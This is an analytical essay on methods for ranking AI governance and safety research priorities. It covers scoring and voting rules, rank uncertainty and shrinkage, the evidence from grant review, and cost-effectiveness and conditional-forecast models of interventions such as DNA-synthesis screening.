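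Changing the numbers on the scale has little effect on the top of this survey's ranking. With a scale from 0 to 4, the first 11 areas keep their places, and the only change in the top 15 is that research on the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models drops from 12th to 14th. Changing the rule for combining scores has a larger effect. The table uses the survey's means to recompute the places of the published top 15 and two areas outside it. An equals sign marks a tie.

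| Research area | Product (published) | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 1 | 1 | 2= |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 2 | 2= | 1 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 3 | 2= | 2= |
| Oversight of language-model agents | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Cyber evaluations | 5 | 5 | 2= |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 6 | 6 | 2= |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 7= | 8= |
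| Multi-agent security | 8 | 7= | 10= |
| Quantifying cyber threats | 9 | 9= | 2= |
| Managing conflicts between values | 10 | 9= | 10= |
| Safety in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 12 | 17= |
| Mechanisms and limits of reasoning | 12 | 9= | 35= |
| Validating interpretability methods | 13 | 13 | 10= |
| Evaluation methodology | 14 | 14 | 8= |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 15= | 10= |
| Communication protocols between agents | 16 | 15= | 10= |
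| Pluralistic value alignment | 19 | 19= | 10= |

Ranking the areas by the sum of their scores barely changes the published order. When they are ranked by their lowest score instead, CBRN evaluations (4.33) replace emergence and scaling patterns (4.25) at the top. Only three people rated the tractability of CBRN evaluations, and if one of them had rated it a point lower, the area would have fallen to joint ninth.

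Work on the mechanisms and limits of reasoning drops furthest, from 12th to joint 35th. All three people who rated its importance gave it 5, which makes up for a tractability mean of 3.5 when the scores are multiplied. O'Brien and colleagues chose multiplication because they thought an area must "excel in both dimensions" to deserve priority. Taking the minimum enforces that condition better than multiplying does. So does a pass mark of 4 on both questions, which they describe but didn't apply consistently. The 15 areas that reach that mark are the top 15 by the minimum. With so few raters, though, a single rating can determine whether an area passes. Safety in multi-agent interactions would have passed if one of seven people had rated its tractability a point higher.

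### Outranking methods

Some tables contain scores that can't sensibly be added or multiplied. *Step 6*, training material from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives an example with a mark out of 20, a numerical rating, a quality grade in words and a yes-or-no answer. Outranking methods handle such tables by comparing options two at a time.

The best known is ELECTRE, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy developed in the 1960s. In its basic form, option X outranks option Y if the criteria on which X does at least as well as Y carry enough of the total weight, say 60%, and Y is not ahead on any criterion by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

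Suppose importance has 65% of the weight in the invented table and the veto threshold is 5 points. The agreement scores higher than the audits on importance and only 3.5 points lower on tractability, so it outranks them. The audits outrank the reporting scheme in the same way. The agreement also scores higher than the reporting scheme on importance, but it scores 6 points lower on tractability, so the veto applies. The reporting scheme can't outrank the agreement either, because tractability has only 35% of the weight. The method therefore doesn't rank these two proposals against each other.

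The original version of ELECTRE produces a shortlist of options that don't outrank one another, and at least one of them outranks each option left off. Here the shortlist consists of the agreement and the reporting scheme. A weighted sum with the same weights would give the agreement 6.9, the audits 6.2 and the reporting scheme 4.5, so the shortlist includes the last-placed proposal but not the second-placed one. With a veto threshold of 7, the agreement would be the only proposal on the shortlist.

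Compensation is very limited, because beating a rival by eight points counts for no more than beating it by one. According to the handbook, weights also change meaning. In a sum or a geometric mean they are exchange rates between criteria, whereas in this kind of method they can express importance, which is how most people understand the term. Outranking is easiest to defend when a committee can agree that some losses are unacceptable but can't agree on how many points of one criterion are worth a point of another. The committee still has to choose the thresholds, and it may not get a complete ranking.

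### Combining the rankings of several people

According to the handbook, building an index is formally the same problem as counting votes, with indicators as the voters and countries as the candidates. A panel that must merge its members' rankings therefore faces the same choice of rules.

A scheme with several raters and several criteria has to combine scores across raters and across criteria, and the order can change the result. Suppose one rater gives an option 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. The first rater gives a second option 5 on both criteria, and the other gives it 1 on both. Both options average 3 on each criterion, so multiplying the averages, as O'Brien and colleagues did, gives 9 for each. Multiplying each rater's scores first and then averaging gives 5 for the first option and 13 for the second. If the criteria are added instead of multiplied,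 the result is the same in either order.

Majority voting doesn't always give a ranking. Imagine three experts who rank the invented proposals as follows:

- Expert 1: agreement, audits, reporting
- Expert 2: audits, reporting, agreement
- Expert 3: reporting, agreement, audits

Two of the three panel members prefer the agreement to the audits, two prefer the audits to reporting, and two prefer reporting to the agreement. Whichever proposal the panel picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

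In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such difficulties. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one group ranking. It sets out four reasonable demands:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
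- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

No rule satisfies all four demands. Majority voting between pairs fails the first, as the example of the three experts shows, and the Borda count fails the third. Panels can still make good decisions, but they have to choose which demand to give up. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores, because scores contain more information than a ranking, but averaging requires one expert's 7 to mean the same as another's.

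A rule that fails the third demand allows rank reversal, in which adding or dropping one option changes the order of the others. Applied to the two criteria in the invented table, the Borda count tied all three proposals at 2 points. The next table adds a fourth proposal that is slightly worse than one of the originals on both criteria.

| Added proposal (importance, tractability) | Agreement | Audits | Reporting | Added proposal |
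|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worse agreement (8, 2) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Worse audits (5, 6) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A worse reporting scheme (1, 8) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Each time, the proposal with an inferior copy wins. Nobody would choose the copy, but it gives the original another option to beat on both criteria. Whoever draws up the list could therefore make any of the three proposals win. Splitting an entry had the opposite effect in the vote on malicious use, where it made the entry lose because each expert had only one vote. Under the sum, the product or the minimum, adding an inferior copy doesn't change which proposal wins, because each option's combined score depends only on its own scores. It can change the winner if the designer rescales the scores to the best and worst options on the list.

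Dropping an option can also change how the others rank. Suppose three members of a five-person board rank audits first, whistleblower protection second and summits third. The other two rank whistleblower protection first, summits second and audits third. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, whistleblower protection wins with 7 points, ahead of audits with 6 and summits with 2. If the board removes summits, which nobody put first, audits beat whistleblower protection by three votes to two.

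### A vote by 44 organisations

Civil-society groups used a points system of this kind in 2025. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) describes a consultation by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. On 11 February, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, 61 participants identified gaps in AI governance and proposed ways to fill them. The organisers condensed the suggestions into 15 proposals and then into 10, to make voting easier. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 organisations ranked the 10 proposals. A first place earned 10 points, a second place 9 and so on, and the organisers averaged each proposal's points across all the organisations.

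| Proposal | Average points |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" for certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits and verification of safety commitments, with penalties | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including groups from the Global South | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
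| Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects in areas such as health and climate | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

Jeanmaire and colleagues call the result a starting point for discussion rather than a definitive ranking. They also read higher scores as stronger consensus, but an average can't show how much respondents agreed. Red lines could average 7.25 because almost everyone put them third or fourth, or because 31 organisations put them first and most of the others ranked them near the bottom or not at all.

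Some ballots must have been incomplete. A full ballot awards 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 points, but the ten averages add up to only 48.82. The organisers ran the vote on the polling platform Slido, and Slido's *Create and run a ranking poll* (2021) explains that an option a participant doesn't rank gets 0 points. The shortfall over 44 ballots is about 272 points. A ballot can fall short by at most 45 points, which happens when it ranks only one proposal, so at least seven organisations left one or more proposals unranked.

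Unranked proposals got 0 points, less than the 1 point for last place on a full ballot. When an organisation ranked only its top five, the organisers could instead have split the remaining points (5, 4, 3, 2 and 1) equally among the other five proposals, giving each 3 points. This would help the proposals that organisations most often left out, but the averages don't show which ones those were.

Another voting rule could have changed the winner. Red lines lead audits by an average of 0.73 points, or 32 points over 44 ballots. The same lead would result if 30 organisations had put audits one place above red lines and the other 14 had put red lines four or five places above audits, with a combined gap of 62 places (62 − 30 = 32). Audits would then win a direct vote by 30 to 14. Counting only first places could also change the winner, because red lines would have averaged 9 points with no first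 places if every ballot had ranked them second.

The averages show that red lines had broad support. A proposal with 10 points on a ballot is ahead of nine others, one with 9 points is ahead of eight, and so on. Red lines received 319 points, so they were ahead in at least 319 − 44 = 275 of the 396 possible comparisons (nine other proposals on each of 44 ballots), or 69%. By the same reasoning, summits were ahead in at most 32%. A different rule might move red lines out of first place, but only an unusual rule would put summits there.

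Tactical voting could also have changed the order. An organisation whose sincere ranking put audits first and red lines second could have helped audits by leaving red lines off its ballot, which would have taken 9 points from red lines. Four such organisations would have taken away 36 points, enough to put audits in front, though there is no sign that anyone voted this way.

The rule probably came with the software. When a user asked in 2021 whether an organiser could set different points for each place, Slido's staff replied that the platform didn't allow it. The organisers had more control over the list of proposals. The audit proposal combines independent audits with verification of companies' safety commitments and penalties for breaking them, so it could attract organisations that cared about only one of these. As separate entries, they would have been similar, and under a points system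 including one might have raised another above competing proposals.

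## How far a rank can be trusted

Changing the weights or the voting rule doesn't change the raters' answers, which are also uncertain. An option can rank too high because only a few people rated it, because its raters all made the same mistake, or because the top-ranked option tends to be one whose errors happened to raise its score.

### Small panels

In the survey of technical research by O'Brien and colleagues, emergence and scaling patterns ranked first with a score of 21.25, partly because three people all rated its importance 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and ranked third. A 3 from the same person would have put it sixth.

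Statisticians usually express this kind of uncertainty as a standard error, which is √(variance / n) for an average of n ratings. The variance measures how much the individual ratings differ. The formula fails for the top area's importance score because its three ratings are identical, which makes both the variance and the standard error zero.

A rank is more useful when more people rated the item. Work on detecting hidden capabilities came sixth with a score of 18.59, and the 16 people who rated it largely agreed. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 17.0 to 20.2, which would cover 3rd to 16th place if every other score stayed the same. The 12 people who rated verifiable and robust AI architectures, which came 45th, disagreed so much that the same calculation gives a range of 8.2 to 17.9, or 71st to 11th place.

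The other scores are uncertain too, so a proper interval for a rank has to allow for errors in all of them. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that does this and applies it to PISA, the international ranking of countries by school achievement. The method compares an option with each of its rivals and counts only the differences too large to put down to chance. If 3 of an area's 75 rivals are clearly better and 40 are clearly worse, its rank lies between 4th and 36th.

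These intervals have to be wide because a long list involves many comparisons. The survey's 76 areas form 2,850 pairs. If all the areas were equally good and an analyst accepted a 5% risk of error on each pair, about 140 pairs would still seem to differ. "Detecting hidden capabilities" scores 5.5 points higher than "AI architectures", which ranks 39 places lower. The interval for that single difference is 0.4 to 10.7, so the lead looks real, but after a standard allowance for 75 comparisons the interval includes zero. This pair is an extreme case because of the disagreement over AI architectures.

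The right interval depends on the question. A reader interested in one area needs only the interval for that area's rank. Comparing the whole table requires wider intervals that hold for every rank at once. A funder with five grants to make can ask for a list of all the areas that might belong in the top five and choose among them on other grounds.

Simulation is easier to explain to a board. In the equal-weight ranking of the three invented proposals, the audits narrowly lead the international agreement. If each of the six underlying scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, a computer can add random errors of that size to the scores, rank the proposals again, and repeat this thousands of times. The audits come first in about 53% of the runs, the agreement in 34% and the reporting scheme in 13%, which a board couldn't tell from the ranking alone.

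### Mistakes that raters share

Adding raters helps only as far as their errors are independent. If each rater's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.3, the average of a hundred raters is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. Adding thousands more would hardly help, because the error variance of the average can't fall below 0.3 times that of a single rater.

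Experts may share errors because they read the same papers or belong to the same professional network. If they are equally too pessimistic about every option, the order stays the same, but it can change if they favour particular options, for example when specialists overrate their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their areas of expertise and use the answers in the analysis. About half of their respondents came from universities and most of the rest from companies and nonprofits, so a future survey could also compare these groups' rankings. A large difference would reveal a bias in at least one group, but groups with similar rankings could still share a mistake.

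Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right. The five areas on which the survey's respondents agreed most all concern evaluation, monitoring or detection, and all rank in the top 15. The case for this work may be strong, but the subject was also popular in early 2025, when the survey closed, and people who follow the same fashion will agree whether or not they are right. The confidence intervals in the Delphi study of AI risks have the same limitation.

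Language models can rate thousands of proposals cheaply, but repeated runs of one model are not independent raters. Averaging the runs reduces random variation, like that in the Sentience Readiness Index, but it does not remove a consistent error, like the model's misreading of "governance failure" in the CSET map. Using several models may not remove it either, because companies train them on much of the same text.

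Comparing a model's ratings with those of experts shows only whether the model reproduces the experts' opinions, including their mistakes. A better test would have the model and a panel of experts predict the results of projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Among the AI governance schemes described so far, none that uses a language model to score or classify options reports such a test.

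### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if every score is right on average, the highest one is probably too high. An option usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the errors in its score were favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are all worth exactly zero. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average.

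The disappointment shrinks as the true differences between the options grow. In the next table, the true values of the three options are evenly spaced and the errors are the same as before.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). A mistake in their original simulation had made the problem look smaller, with a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. The problem gets worse as the list gets longer, and with 76 options of equal worth, the highest estimate would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high on average.

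Technology companies have the same problem when they test product changes on random groups of users and launch the ones that did best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the measured effects of the launched changes are often too high. A company can measure the effect again after the launch, but a foundation that pays for treaty research will rarely get a second measurement.

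The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average:

adjusted score = average + reliability × (score − average)

Reliability is a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between options:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

Shrinkage lowers the top score, but it can change the order only if some scores are more reliable than others.

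The 2025 survey is a good example because the number of raters differs so much between areas. The mean importance ratings of its 76 areas average 3.82 and have a variance of about 0.44. If individual ratings of the same area typically have a variance of 1, which is within the range O'Brien and colleagues published, rater error accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.44, leaving 0.25 for real differences between areas. An average of n ratings then has an error variance of 1/n, so its reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/n). That is 43% for three raters, 69% for nine and 80% for sixteen.

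The top area's importance score falls from 5.00 to 3.82 + 0.43 × 1.18 = 4.33. Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents, which had nine raters, falls only from 4.67 to 3.82 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 4.41, and is now ahead. Using the same reliabilities for tractability, which averages 3.53, gives these adjusted promise scores:

| Research area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Published score and place | Adjusted score and place |
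|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of language-model agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 17.7 (1st) |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 17.5 (2nd) |
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 3, 4 | 21.25 (1st) | 16.8 (3rd) |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4, 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 16.7 (4th) |
| Evaluation methodology | 14, 15 | 17.40 (14th) | 16.5 (5th) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3, 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 16.2 (8th) |

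The adjusted order depends on the assumed variances. Here the rater variance is four times the real variance. If it were less than about 1.4 times the real variance, emergence and scaling patterns would return to first place.

Shrinkage corrects only for random error, not for mistakes that all the raters share. It also assumes that an option with few ratings is probably close to average, which penalises unfamiliar ideas. If only three people have rated an option and all three gave it a 5, that is a reason to look for more raters before spending $10 million. Ten more ratings would cost very little by comparison.

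### Simple formulas against expert judgement

People who choose without a scoring scheme make errors too, so the most important evidence compares the two approaches. The best-known evidence in favour of scoring comes from the psychologist Dawes, whose 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compared experts' overall judgements with formulas that added up the same kinds of information. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcomes.

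| What the predictions were about | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients (29 clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois graduate students (80 Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same 90 students (41 Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

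Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison. They also beat the fitted weights except in the study of 861 patients, which had enough data to estimate the weights well. The Oregon comparison is weaker than it looks because the committee's scale had changed from year to year, so its figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students for whom Dawes had faculty ratings.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. A formula also treats the same information the same way each time, whereas a tired or distracted expert may not.

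A possible exception is a study of 43 bank loan officers who tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and formulas modelled on their judgements 72%, but a reanalysis that rescaled the financial data reversed the result. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better than either the officers or the formulas, at 80%.

AI governance mostly lacks the conditions of these studies. The researchers had dozens or hundreds of similar cases and could measure the outcome within a few years. Most of their inputs were measurements made beforehand, such as test scores and grades, and they already knew that a higher test score was a good sign. In AI governance the inputs are opinions. An expert who likes a proposal may rate it high on every criterion, and the formula then counts that one overall impression several times. Experts don't even agree on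 whether the effect of tighter regulation or export controls is good or bad.

Equal weights also work best when the criteria don't conflict. Suppose two analysts use the same scores on two criteria, but each gives double weight to a different one. If the criteria have equal spread and a correlation of r, the analysts' totals have a correlation of (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). This is 0.80 when the criteria are unrelated, as Dawes notes, but 0.50 when r = −0.5 and zero when r = −0.8. Importance and tractability have a correlation of about +0.5 across the 76 areas in the 2025 survey, so the weights would matter little there. In the invented example of three governance proposals, the correlation is −0.98, so the ranking depends on the weights.

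Dawes discussed decisions whose success nobody can measure. Universities, for example, want to admit students who will flourish professionally decades later, and he argued that a sum of test scores, grades and recommendations was still a better guide than intuition. He pointed out that critics had had 25 years to find cases where human judges did better and had failed. That puts the burden of proof on people who trust their intuition, but the argument relies on an analogy with outcomes that researchers could measure.

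His example closest to a policy dispute came from Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet in 1974 and civil liberties groups opposed it. Two researchers asked policymakers which effects mattered, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that rated better than the existing one on all three counts, and the city council accepted it. Separating facts from values settled the argument, but experts rating a treaty can't test it before it is signed, as ballistics experts can test a bullet.

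*Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) takes the opposing view. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises Hubbard's criticism that scoring methods are popular in risk management because they are easy to use, although many of the common ones are flawed. One such flaw is the arithmetic on ordinal grades that Krisper criticises. Dawes's formulas avoided this because they used standardised measurements, and he called it nonsensical to add test scores and grades without standardising them first.

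These criticisms are compatible with Dawes, because he tested formulas with good inputs, while Hubbard and Krisper object to poor inputs and careless arithmetic. Neither line of work directly compares a panel that scores AI governance proposals with a similar panel that only discusses them and votes.

### Evidence from grant review

Grant review is closer to AI governance, because reviewers judge whether a proposed project will succeed and funders turn the scores into a ranking. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for 23,414 ratings at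 the Austrian Science Fund.

When reviewers often disagree, a small panel's average score is unreliable. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.3, the average of n reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.3n / (1 + 0.3(n − 1)). Three reviewers give 0.56, and it takes ten to exceed 0.8. Many areas in the 2025 survey had only three or four raters.

Reviewers seem to agree least about the strongest proposals, which matter most to a funder. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding cut-off to the scores given by pairs of reviewers. The pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. So a panel may be good at discarding weak proposals but poor at choosing among the rest.

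Choosing reviewers more carefully may not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' experience, expertise, similarity to one another and other factors mostly had small effects. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on applications to a European Union research programme, both before and after the experts met to discuss each proposal. It attributes this partly to the proposals being generally strong.

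Some studies also check scores against results. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found that reviewers' scores correlated moderately with later citations for the 227 projects that a programme had funded out of 2,063 applications. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health that had scored in the top 20%. Within that group, scores were a poor predictor of a project's productivity. *Research Funding* describes scores in this range as predicting scarcely better than chance, although an earlier analysis of more than 130,000 funded grants had found a correlation.

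The weak results may understate what reviewers know. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) point out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that the agency funds only a narrow range of high-scoring applications, so nobody sees what the rejected ones would have achieved. Projects funded despite slightly worse scores are not typical of their group, and applicants often fix problems that the reviewers found. Scores could therefore separate good applications from bad ones even if they fail to rank the best ones correctly. A funder of AI governance work would be wise to use scores to remove weak options, not to choose between third and fourth place.

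Reviewers' overall scores have a poor record, but they are closer to the expert judgements that Dawes tested than to his formulas, so that record isn't evidence against adding up separate criteria. It does cast doubt on the inputs to most AI governance rankings, which are similar judgements from smaller panels.

### Checks against later events

None of the AI governance rankings described so far reports a test against later outcomes. Researchers have checked how the rankings change with different weights and whether raters agree, but a ranking can pass both checks and still be wrong.

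The 2025 survey could provide a partial test after March 2027, when the two-year period in its tractability question ends. Researchers could find out which areas had received roughly $10 million of new money, and ask judges who had not seen the ranking to assess progress on the indicators that respondents suggested for each area.

The main obstacle is one that Lindner and Nakamura found in medical research. If funders follow the ranking, only the top areas will receive money, and nobody will learn whether the lower ones would have done as well. A funder could avoid this by setting aside part of its budget for areas just below the cut-off and choosing among them at random. The comparison would test only tractability. Finding out whether the research reduced severe harm would take much longer, and might never be possible if the harm was already rare.

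## Estimating effects directly: cost-effectiveness models and conditional forecasts

Unlike a forecast, a score such as a promise score of 19.7 can't be checked against later events. Some analysts therefore drop scores and estimate what each option would achieve, in units such as deaths averted or percentage points of risk. The three-factor formula also estimates good done per dollar, but usually for whole problems. A cost-effectiveness model estimates it for a single proposal, tracing the steps from the grant to the harm it might prevent.

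### A model of one proposal

Suppose a funder is considering a $2 million grant to a campaign for a law that would make companies screen customers and orders for synthetic DNA. The aim is to prevent epidemics that people cause, whether by accident or on purpose. The model has five inputs, all invented:

| Input | Middle value | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 30% | 15–60% | 6% |
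| Part of that chance owed to the grant | 10% | 2–50% | 30% |
| Compliance by companies | 70% | 50–98% | 1% |
| Deaths averted at full compliance | 1,000 | 100–10,000 | 62% |
| Cost | $2 million | $1.6–2.5 million | 1% |

The second row accounts for the chance that the law would pass without the grant. If the law has a 30% chance of passing with the grant, and a tenth of that chance is due to the grant, it would have had a 27% chance without it. The figure of 1,000 deaths is based on the assumption that full compliance would, for ten years, take 0.1 percentage points off the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The middle values give 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 21 deaths averted, at about $95,000 each.

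That figure is far less certain than it looks. Suppose each input is independent and follows a lognormal distribution, in which half the middle value is as likely as double. The widths of the ranges, measured in factors of ten, then combine like this:

√(0.60² + 1.40² + 0.29² + 2.00² + 0.19²) = 2.54

The cost per death averted could therefore be anywhere from about $5,000 to $1.8 million, a roughly 345-fold range. Combining all the best values and then all the worst would give a 30,000-fold range, but that requires all five guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

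Most of the range's width comes from uncertainty about the effect on deaths. If the funder knew that effect exactly, the range would shrink from 345-fold to about 36-fold. Knowing only the compliance rate exactly would narrow it from 345-fold to about 330-fold, so a month spent studying compliance would be mostly wasted.

The average result is about 90 deaths averted, compared with a median of 21. A few very favourable combinations pull the average up, even after discarding impossible values such as compliance above 100%. A funder who wants to save the most lives in expectation should use the average, but it depends on outcomes that probably won't happen.

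Giving a range doesn't correct errors in how a model is built. This model assumes that 70% compliance achieves 70% of the benefit, but a person who wants dangerous DNA can look for a company that doesn't screen. If such companies are easy to find, the law may achieve very little until nearly all companies comply.

Surveys can supply some of the inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, has asked when a government will restrict the release of an AI system. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives 25% odds of this happening by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a release, because the models had already been released. Anyone who uses such a forecast in a cost-effectiveness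 model has to check that both refer to the same event.

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) built a similar chain of estimates for GovAI, the research centre behind the survey of safety practices. He guessed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain if it happened at all, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder if it happened there. He also guessed that GovAI's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The product is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.162%, but he published 0.081%, which is the result of also multiplying by the initial 50%. The five-point gain already accounts for that 50%.

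He then replaced the single values with ranges and reported a 0.52% reduction in existential risk, but the ranges he printed give an average of about 0.05%. This average is lower than the point estimate mostly because he had also revised the last input, lowering its middle value from 5 percentage points to 1, with a range of 0.1 to 10.

Sempere's conclusion holds despite his arithmetic errors. He used another researcher's suggestion that a 0.01% reduction in existential risk is worth $100 million to $1 billion. If GovAI's work reduced the risk by 0.05%, it would be worth $500 million to $5 billion, still far above its budget. The main weakness is his estimate of GovAI's effect on the chance of a good outcome, which he inferred mainly from Allan Dafoe's senior governance post at DeepMind. Readers can find this weakness and the arithmetic errors because Sempere showed every step.

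Other models estimate an intermediate outcome rather than the reduction in harm. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates the benefits of a prize, a social event and a workshop in "quality-adjusted research years". This avoids guessing how much a year of research reduces risk, but the results can't be used to compare these programs with a law. The organisation intends its models to support strategic decisions, not determine them.

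### Forecasts with and without a policy

The most uncertain input in the screening example was the effect on deaths. Conditional forecasting estimates such effects by asking the same people for two probabilities:

estimated effect = P(harm without the policy) − P(harm with the policy)

An analyst who repeats the question for several policies can rank them by the difference. The answers are all in the same unit, so the analyst doesn't have to choose weights but still needs the cost of each policy.

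Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, applied conditional forecasting to biological risks from large language models (LLMs). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, under 13 scenarios for what AI could do and under several safeguards.

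| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA synthesis | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models required companies to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around their restrictions. The safeguard on synthesis was a legal duty to screen customers and orders, as in the invented campaign. Together they cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would avert 850 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people. That estimate covers all the safeguards combined, so a campaigner for screening alone can't claim all of it.

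It is also a difference between two medians, which may differ from the reduction a typical expert expects. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.4%, 1.25% and 3% without the safeguards, and at 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.3% with them. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, so they differ by 0.85 points. But the experts' individual reductions are 0, 0.05 and 2.7 points, with a median of 0.05. An analyst should calculate each expert's reduction first, then summarise the reductions.

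The panel was badly wrong about timing. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. A conditional forecast can still be useful, because it estimates the risk if the event happens, not when the event will happen. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

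A later panel didn't draw that conclusion. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after o3's result for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members, but it suggests that people may react less to an event than they predict they will, perhaps because a test looks less impressive once a model has passed it.

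For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later asked economists and others to predict how much each of six policies would change American GDP and the share of people in the labour force. Respondents answered once without assuming anything about AI progress and once assuming that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. They included 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records, and 401 members of the public (beSpacific, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

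Respondents also said whether they supported each policy. Among economists, 71.8% favoured retraining workers for AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. Asking about effects and support separately helps explain such results. An economist who opposes a job guarantee may expect it to shrink the economy, or may expect no such harm and object on principle, and a single priority score would not distinguish these reasons.

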